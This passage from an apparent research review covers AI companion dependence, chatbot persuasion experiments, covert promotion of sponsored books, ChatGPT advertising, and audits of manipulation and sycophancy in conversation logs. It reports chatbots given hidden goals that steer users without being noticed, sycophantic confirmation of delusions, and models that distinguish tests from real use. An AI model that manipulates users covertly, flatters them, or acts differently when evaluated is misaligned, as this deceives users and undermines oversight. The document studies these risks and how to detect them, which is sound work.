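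Loneliness probably leads some people to use companion chatbots. In Zhang and colleagues' data, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) also treat loneliness as a cause of closeness to a companion, not just a result. They used a survey of 277 companion users to test a model in which loneliness predicts intimacy, depending on users' age and how insecure their attachments are, but they caution that data from a single point in time limit conclusions about causes. But loneliness can't fully explain why people use companions. Single people in Zhang and colleagues' survey were slightly less likely than others to give companionship as their main reason. The Wheatley Institute, which surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, found that 15 per cent of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked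 to a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner.

Causation could also run in both directions at once. A lonely man might turn to an AI companion and feel better that evening, but go out less as a result and be lonelier a few months later. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility, and some of their participants described experiencing it. They also tested whether AI companionship offset the lower wellbeing of people with few friends, and found no sign that it did. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applied statistical methods to companion users' Reddit posts to look for evidence of cause and effect. The results were mixed, and included more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. These methods can adjust for what people wrote earlier, but not for a bereavement or breakup they never mentioned.

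Surveys of current users can overstate or understate an app's benefits. Zhang and colleagues included only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Their sample therefore missed people who stopped because they found it useless and people who stopped because they felt better and no longer needed it. Following new users for a year, including those who stop using the app, would avoid this problem.

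### Whether this is dependence

Studies of dependence on AI companions often measure different things. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76 per cent of about 1,000 chatbot users scored as lightly to moderately dependent on a questionnaire. A category that includes three-quarters of users probably covers much ordinary use. According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, there is no official clinical diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, and researchers have often adapted criteria from work on gaming, social media and the internet.

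Those criteria include repeated failure to cut down and conflict with work or relationships, and some people report both. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, studied users' own accounts and distinguished people absorbed in role play, people attached to a companion and people who could not stop asking questions. According to Neuroscience News, the study covered hundreds of accounts, including reports of failed attempts to quit. Such accounts show that some people have the problem, but not how common it is, since people who use chatbots without difficulty have little reason to write about it.

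*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* distinguishes affection for a companion, which can make people want to return to a conversation, from emotional dependence, which concerns how strongly they rely on the companion to manage distress and whether they keep control over their use. By that distinction, missing a companion or talking to one every night is not enough to show dependence. The randomised trials can't settle whether companions cause addiction, because four weeks is a short time to develop an addiction and ethical researchers would stop a trial if participants showed serious signs of it.

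An app can also manipulate people who are not addicted to it. The participants who stayed to hear one more thing had used the companion for fifteen minutes, and the woman who paid to end a quarrel with her AI boyfriend may not have had any disorder. A company could learn much more about dependence by switching off the clingy replies and notifications for a random group of users, then asking both groups some months later whether they had tried to cut down and whether they had succeeded. Outsiders can't easily do this because the conversations are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that is instead using court documents to piece together how unhealthy attachments develop.

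## Persuasion in conversation and its use to sell

A chatbot can change what people believe or buy without making them fond of it. In recent experiments, a single ten-minute or so conversation shifted people's political opinions or changed which book they chose. The researchers had told the chatbots to persuade, so the experiments show what a chatbot can do for a company or campaign that gives it the same instruction. Companies have had more reason to give that instruction since chatbots began to carry ads. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and promises that they don't affect the chatbot's answers, but outsiders can check only part of that promise.

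### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for a set position, then rated the statement again. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

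A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points. In an earlier test, GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month after the conversation.

The researchers then varied several things that might make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
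| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 points |
| A reward model picks each reply (open models) | +2.3 points |
| A reward model picks each reply (commercial models) | +0.6 points |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3 points, not significant |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 points |
| Information about the user | +0.4 points |

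Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model like the one Chai used to lengthen conversations, except that theirs predicted changes of opinion. They trained it on 56,283 conversations and used it to choose from at least 12 drafts of each reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Small open models can run on a laptop, so a persuasive chatbot does not require a large company's resources. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose between.

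Later training also mattered more than size among the leading models. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. The researchers' fitted curve predicts a gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

To test prompting, the researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. The simplest, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved opinions by 8.3 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more. Some methods with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the simplest instruction, including moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which encourages people to talk about their experiences.

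The models seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its plausible range was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99, because there were so few instructions to compare.

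Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of these claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. This doesn't establish that false claims are more convincing than true ones, since a model pressed for 25 facts may run out of accurate ones. But a reward model that predicts changes of opinion doesn't reward accuracy, and few people can check 25 claims in nine minutes, the average length of a conversation. Changing someone's mind with accurate evidence is ordinary persuasion, but a chatbot that does so with invented evidence has induced a mistake, which is manipulation on Noggle's account.

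Personalisation added surprisingly little, less than one point with any method. The researchers tried giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that came with personal details, and having the reward model use those details to choose replies. Most of the effect came from a good general method, as in the choice competition with timed rewards. But the personal details were mostly a short list of demographic and political facts, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that has heard a user's confidences for months.

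### Chatbots against professional persuaders

Persuasive people can also supply facts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots are more persuasive than people. They used the same kind of conversation and measured how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | Chatbots' lead over them |
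|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the chatbot that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

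The chatbots lost their advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters when the researchers limited the chatbots' replies to about the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, the chatbots wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote about 54 words and took about 95 seconds. This result supports the explanation from the 2025 experiments that chatbots persuade by providing more information. However, the researchers limited length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

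The researchers also found that chatbots were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children. All the persuasion took place in text, so the canvassers couldn't use their voices or smiles, but AI shopping assistants also work mostly in text.

### Choosing a book from a sponsored chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether a chatbot could steer people towards products that a company wants to sell. They had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. A fifth of the books were randomly labelled as sponsored, so these were no better or worse than the others on average, and a shopper who picked at random would choose one 20 per cent of the time.

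Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. The study had five conditions, with about 400 people in each.

| Condition | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
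| Search with placement | Listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | Told the chatbot to steer people towards them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | Told the chatbot to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

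Putting sponsored books first made little difference. The gap between search and chat in the first two rows could be due to chance, so people don't seem to follow a recommendation just because it comes in a conversation. But the instruction to persuade added 34 percentage points, so about a third of shoppers chose a sponsored book when they would otherwise have chosen something else. The five models did not differ significantly.

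The labels were less effective than Salvi and colleagues had predicted. With a warning at the start and a label on every sponsored book, the share of people who chose one fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the result doesn't show that labels do nothing. The researchers also tested the unlabelled condition in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, with separate groups of recruits. But even if labels reduced the share by 12 points, the chatbot would still be far more effective than placement.

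Concealment reduced the chatbot's sales of sponsored books by about a third and halved the detection score. A seller would therefore have to choose between higher sales now and a lower risk of discovery. The concealed version still sold many more sponsored books than placement did.

### Why so few people noticed

After the task, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the proportion of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

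Most of the low scores came from people who noticed nothing. In the unlabelled persuasion condition, only 22.3 per cent of participants reported bias, but 80.1 per cent of the books this group named were sponsored. With concealment, 14.6 per cent reported bias, and 68 per cent of their answers were right. People who suspected the tactics could therefore usually recognise them.

The score of 35.1 per cent in the labelled condition is harder to interpret, because these participants had seen the labels and many presumably knew which books had sponsors. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion did not count as bias, in which case the score understates what they knew.

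### How the chatbots sold the books

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a thriller to read on a long flight, and it recommends three, one of them sponsored. It might call the sponsored book impossible to put down and ideal for someone who, like her, enjoys clever detectives. It might say the second is well written but slow for some readers, and describe the third in a single flat sentence. The sponsored book would seem clearly the best, and she might never look at the other two again.

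This example is invented, but Salvi and colleagues found the same tactics in the transcripts. When free to persuade openly, the chatbots used superlatives and emotional language for almost every sponsored book and hardly any of the others. They tailored their descriptions to the shopper 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books, and added caveats 55 points more often for the others. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims were rare, with a difference of only 3 points between sponsored and other books.

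Criticising the alternatives seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored books. Caveats about other books were the strongest predictor that a shopper would choose a sponsored one, followed by perfunctory descriptions of the others and then by tailoring. The chatbots chose these tactics in response to each conversation, so some shoppers may have both prompted more of them and been easier to persuade. Still, the finding helps to explain why labels had a weak effect, since a label on a sponsored book does not alert the shopper to the caveats attached to other books.

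Tailoring mattered here, although personal details added little to political persuasion. A recommendation has to match what the shopper likes, which she has just told the chatbot, whereas an argument about immigration is much the same for every listener.

These conversations fit Smith and colleagues' definition of manipulation because the chatbot had a purpose that the shopper could not see. The labelled version is closer to open selling, but a shopper who knows that a book is sponsored may still not realise that the chatbot is describing the other books less favourably because of the sponsorship.

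### Whether people regretted their choice

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. The share who kept it ranged from 30.3 to 38.7 per cent across conditions, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had convinced participants, reasoning that people who had merely gone along would have taken the dollar.

This is good evidence that the persuaded shoppers did not value their books less than the others did, but weaker evidence that they were equally well served. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar, so most of them can't have wanted their book very much. A persuasive description may also raise the value people put on a book before they have read it. Participants in the chat conditions were more satisfied with the experience than those who used search, but no more confident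 that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points after search, which could be chance, by 3.2 points after chat with placement, and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions. About 35 per cent had kept their book before being told, so a fall of 5 points means that about one in seven of them gave it up.

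People who had seen the labels changed their minds as often as those who had not. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels. Most people who had kept their book kept it again, perhaps because it still appealed to them. Nobody had spent their own money, so people who learned the same thing about a sofa or a pension they had bought might react more strongly.

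### An instruction, not a habit

In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, the models promoted sponsored books because the researchers told them to. When the researchers put sponsored books first but didn't tell the models to promote them, the models described them in almost the same way as the others. The results therefore show a capability that any company with a sponsor could use, but give no sign that these models favour sponsors without being told to.

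A chatbot could acquire the habit through training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on records of changed opinions to pick persuasive replies, and a shop could train one on purchase records in the same way. If caveats about rival products were followed by sales of the profitable ones, the chatbot would add more caveats without being told to. Neither team tested this. A company that wanted to rule it out would have to check what its training rewards as well as the instructions it writes.

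### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 with adults in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, but not on the more expensive plans. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. The company said it would not show ads to people it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Advertisers receive totals, such as total views and clicks, but do not receive users' conversations.

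The software that picks the ads runs alongside the model that writes the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find possible ads.
2. A language model trained for this task interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
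3. Further checks cover each ad's eligibility, relevance and engagement, along with the advertiser's targeting and budget.
4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A final check removes ads that are inappropriate or arrive too late.
6. The ad appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction that a different model has written.

A woman planning a dinner party might get a recipe from ChatGPT with an ad for a grocery delivery service below it. The ad system uses separate models and code, and if it fails, she still gets the recipe. OpenAI promises that advertising does not affect the recipe.

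According to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October, and its ads had reached 89 countries. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave that figure in early December, after the Cyber Monday sales. The rate had been $2 billion a year before the holiday season. Friar cautioned that the $3 billion figure extrapolates from a single peak day, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026), so the $2 billion figure is the better guide to ordinary trading. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026.

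It is less clear how well the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn in August that they were not seeing results. A few days later, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) described an online shop that had earned three times what it spent, but that is only one advertiser. If ads below the answer turn out to be weak, that would fit the bookshop experiment, in which placement alone hardly changed what people chose.

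It would also give OpenAI a reason to bring advertisers closer to the conversation. In September the company began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* says these let people start a conversation with a business-sponsored agent after clicking an ad. This is more open than the bookshop experiment because the user chooses to enter the conversation. But the sponsor has an obvious reason to want its agent to persuade, and the promise of independence applies to ChatGPT's own answers. The labelled condition suggests that knowing about the sponsor may not protect people much.

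### What outsiders can check

Anyone with a free account can check whether ads carry labels and stay below the answer. People with technical skills can also inspect the data that ChatGPT sends to a user's browser. AI Beat (2026) summarises one such analysis, which found that ads arrive as separate objects in the same stream as the answer's text. The shared stream doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because two independent systems can send their output through one connection.

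The data in the browser can't show how the model came to write the answer. Outsiders don't see the full instructions the model receives, the feedback it trained on or the figures OpenAI uses to choose between versions. Salvi and colleagues similarly argue that shopping chatbots in general are hard to audit without access to their objectives and logs.

OpenAI also reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust. Those measures can't confirm that answers are independent of the ads, since most people in the bookshop experiment did not notice when a chatbot's answers were biased.

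In a better test, researchers could open many new free accounts, turn ads off in half of them, ask all of them the same shopping questions and compare how often ChatGPT recommends its advertisers' products to each group. A bias as large as the one in the bookshop experiment would be easy to find. If recommendations of advertisers' products rose from 20 to 60 per cent, about 20 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a rise from 20 to 22 per cent would take about 6,500 answers from each group, but even a rise that small could be worth a lot of money across a billion users.

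This test would miss any influence that reaches every account equally. If advertising revenue had shaped the model's training, accounts with and without ads would get the same biased answers. Researchers could look for this bias by tracking how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after the company starts to advertise, but companies often launch products and seek publicity when they start advertising, which could also increase recommendations.

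### How ads could still reward longer use

Ads can give a company a reason to prolong conversations even if advertisers have no influence over the replies. As with companion apps that show ads, longer conversations are more profitable whenever the average ad income from a reply exceeds the cost of producing it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one reply in ten carries an ad and that each ad earns 3 cents on average, or 0.3 cents per reply. If a reply costs 0.1 cents to produce, ten more replies bring in a profit of 2 cents. If it costs 0.5 cents, the company loses 2 cents on those ten replies and would do better if the user left. OpenAI has not published the figures that would show which case applies.

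OpenAI's incentive to prolong conversations may be weak at present, because it has more ad space than it can sell. It has signed deals with two advertising technology firms to fill the unused space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Extra conversation earns OpenAI little until advertisers fill more of that space.

OpenAI's plans depend on earning much more from each user. Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026) reports that the company has told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, when it assumes it will have 2.75 billion weekly users. Annual ad revenue per weekly user would rise from about $2 to about $36. The company could achieve this through more ads, higher ad prices or longer use. In December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth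 Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted employees to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of attracting more users.

OpenAI can charge higher prices for ads without making conversations longer. By August, advertisers in most campaigns were bidding per click or aiming their bids at an outcome such as a sale, so an ad is worth far more when shown to someone about to buy a kettle than to someone passing the time. This rewards OpenAI for matching ads to users well, which users may welcome. It could also reward OpenAI if its chatbot steers conversations towards shopping, perhaps by ending an answer about tea with an offer to compare kettles.

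Advertising is most likely to affect answers through OpenAI's choice between versions of the model. The company already compares versions by how much people use them, as it did before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. If it also compared them by revenue, a version that kept people talking or asked them about products such as kettles would have an advantage, even if the ad software remained entirely separate. This incentive isn't evidence that OpenAI chooses versions this way. The company could address the concern by publishing the measures it uses to approve a release and stating that advertising revenue is not among them.

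### Other assistants and commissions

OpenAI's main competitors have made different choices about advertising. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its chatbot Claude would stay free of ads, partly because advertising gives a company a reason to maximise the time people spend with its product. Google places ads in the AI-written answers in its search engine. Meta said in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, so a conversation with the assistant can earn Meta money without containing an ad.

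Such policies can change. Salvi and colleagues note that companies in this business had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI has promised always to offer an ad-free plan but has left open whether other paid plans will carry ads. People who can't afford the ad-free plan would then see most of the ads.

Commissions put more direct pressure on a chatbot's answers than ads do. An ad can sit below an impartial answer and still earn money, but a commission depends on what the user buys, which the answer influences. Suppose two shops sell similar kettles for £40, and one pays the chatbot's owner 5 per cent of each sale. The owner earns £2 only if the user buys from that shop. Charging every shop the same rate would remove the reason to favour one over another, but the owner would still earn more from a more expensive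 kettle, and nothing if the chatbot advised the user to keep the old one.

When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a fee on each sale and that the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT showed. This is as hard for outsiders to check as it is with ads, but with commissions researchers can also compare recommendations for shops that pay with those for similar shops that don't.

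A company whose assistant carries no ads and earns no commissions still has a reason to make it please users, who can cancel their subscriptions. GPT-4o became very flattering in April 2025, ten months before ChatGPT carried its first ad.

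## How common manipulation is and who can detect it

Experiments show that AI systems can manipulate people, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often they do so in ordinary use. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread. They also warn that manipulation is hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. The best figures, from companies' own records, suggest that serious cases make up about one in a thousand chatbot conversations or fewer, which could still mean tens of thousands a day on a popular service.

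### What Anthropic found in its logs

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A small model set aside conversations where this was very unlikely, such as coding help, and a stronger model rated the remaining 110,000 or so from "none" to "severe". Anthropic reports the rates in its summary of the study.

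| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

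The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, against less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. The overall average therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly asks Claude about her marriage.

In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that intelligence services were stalking them. In others, it wrote users' messages to their partners word for word. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of resulting harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. In about 1 in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret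 a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

The study doesn't measure manipulation as such. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and that Claude went along with them rather than pushing them. A user who keeps asking for moral opinions and gets honest ones may count as having handed over a value judgement, though nothing manipulative has happened. Conversely, a chatbot that used true statements to steer a shopper towards a sponsor's kettle would probably count as harmless. The overlap with manipulation is greatest for distorted beliefs, where the most common mechanism was flattering agreement, because a user who asks whether her suspicions are right hasn't asked to have them confirmed.

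Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where users seemed to regret what they had done, but above average where they had taken on a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. Training on these ratings could therefore make the problem worse. However, people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply in the same conversation.

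The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. Its picks were about as disempowering as replies chosen at random.

### From a small rate to a large count

Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the rates they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The 100 million is an assumption, and other chatbots may behave differently from Claude and attract different users.

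OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a figure for people instead. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, according to a figure that Sharma and colleagues cite, so the estimate amounts to

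0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

The percentage and the user count need to come from the same date. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October 2026, and 0.15 per cent of that is 1.8 million, but the percentage may well have changed since OpenAI estimated it. OpenAI also warned that its estimate could change materially as its methods improved. The estimate describes users' attachment, whether or not the chatbot encouraged it, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT manipulated 1.2 million people.

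A rate per conversation also can't be turned into a rate per person without knowing how the cases are spread across people. If every conversation had the same 1 in 1,300 chance of being severe, someone with 20 conversations a week would have a 1.5 per cent chance of a severe one each week. If a few people had severe conversations every day, far fewer people would be affected, but much more seriously. The Claude study can't show which is closer to the truth because it rated each conversation separately and did not link those from the same person.

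### Why most alerts would be false

A company might want to act on individual conversations, for example by warning the user. It then runs into the difficulty that even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of affected conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If 1 conversation in 1,300 is affected, the results for 1.3 million conversations are:

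| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Unaffected | 12,990 | 1,286,010 | 1,299,000 |
| Total | 13,890 | 1,286,110 | 1,300,000 |

Only 900 of the 13,890 alerts are correct, or about 6.5 per cent. The detector wrongly flags just 1 per cent of unaffected conversations, but there are so many of these conversations that false alerts outnumber correct ones by about 14 to 1. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,440 unaffected conversations. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its own monitoring and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

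The same detector would do much better where the problem is common. If it looked for moderate as well as severe cases in conversations about relationships, where the rate is about 8 per cent, its alerts would be right 89 per cent of the time. A company that searched only those conversations would miss cases elsewhere.

False alarms also make it hard to estimate how common a problem is. In the example, the detector flags 1.07 per cent of all conversations, and a researcher who knows its error rates exactly can calculate the true rate of 1 in 1,300. If she thought the false-alarm rate was 0.95 per cent instead of 1 per cent, she would get about 1 in 750.

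The Claude figures are open to errors of this kind. Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against one person's ratings of 50 conversations on a four-level scale. The ratings matched exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. The severe rate for distorted beliefs corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the classifier wrongly gave a severe rating to just 1 per cent of the 110,000 conversations it assessed, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. There were also errors in the other direction. When the researchers tested the small model that did the first sorting, it missed about 12 per cent of conversations with moderate or severe potential. They caution against treating their rates as precise, and the true rate of severe cases could be well below 1 in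 1,300 or somewhat above it.

### How often models try and how often they succeed

Researchers can also test models directly. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kran and colleagues, checks a model's replies to single prompts for manipulative patterns such as sycophancy and trying to keep the user talking. Such tests are easy to repeat on each new model, but they record only attempts at manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that benchmarks are not enough, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind. Benchmarks can also miss harm aimed at vulnerable users, as the therapy experiment showed, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

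Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore measured attempts and success separately. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and most then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics with some participants. For others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The remaining participants read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, people could give up part of their bonus payment to act on their view, for example by donating it to a campaign group that the researchers had invented.

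Another model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one of them in 30.3 per cent of replies when the instructions called for them and in 8.8 per cent when they did not. Yet the more manipulative version was not significantly better at changing people's views on policy or getting them to act. Both versions did better than the cards at changing views and getting people to sign a petition. The more manipulative version changed significantly more minds only in health. In finance, it strengthened more people's existing views but did not persuade significantly more people to stake money.

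A high rate of attempts is therefore weak evidence of a high rate of success. People were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, though the model may have used these appeals when someone was already resisting. They were more likely to adopt it when the model disparaged an opposing group. The measure of success doesn't isolate manipulation, since honest arguments also change minds, and more than nine in ten replies in the gentler version contained none of the eight tactics. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

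The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal in both versions, so neither 30.3 nor 8.8 per cent is an estimate of how often it manipulates ordinary users. They also found more manipulative replies in conversations with simulated users than with real people, which is a reason to be cautious about tests that rely on simulations.

Developers publish some test results when they release models. Google included part of this research in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, but the rates of manipulative replies appeared only in the later study. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future releases. On its own set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 97 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians who judged replies to such conversations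 found 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Across OpenAI's mental health reviews, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was good only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. These results again measure the model's behaviour and don't show whether any users became less dependent on it.

### What users notice

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT recognise sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users had learned to spot stock phrases, such as praise for the question at the start of a reply. One user, who was relying on ChatGPT to build a company, deliberately suggested ideas with weak business logic, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others noticed that answers changed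 with the wording of the question, or compared answers with a book or another chatbot.

Setting a trap for a chatbot works only if the user already knows the right answer, and the man with the restaurant plan doesn't. He could instead pretend to be someone else, as one Reddit user did, perhaps by presenting the plan as a stranger's and asking whether to lend the stranger money. Asking a second chatbot may help less, because the 11 models Cheng and colleagues tested were on average much more likely than people to approve of a user's actions.

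The forum can't show how many users notice sycophancy, since people who never noticed it had no reason to post. For the same reason, the study's percentages aren't rates among users. About 1.4 per cent of the discussion concerned addiction, for instance, but the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy.

Experiments in which researchers question every participant suggest that most people miss this kind of influence. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote about social media with suggestions from a biased AI, and fewer than 30 per cent detected the bias. Most shoppers in the bookshop experiment also did not notice that the chatbot was promoting sponsored books.

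Pointing out manipulative tactics during the conversation can greatly reduce their effect. Smith and colleagues had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging someone towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM then tagged each manipulative reply, and users could click to see which phrase was the problem and what motive it might serve. People without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with it.

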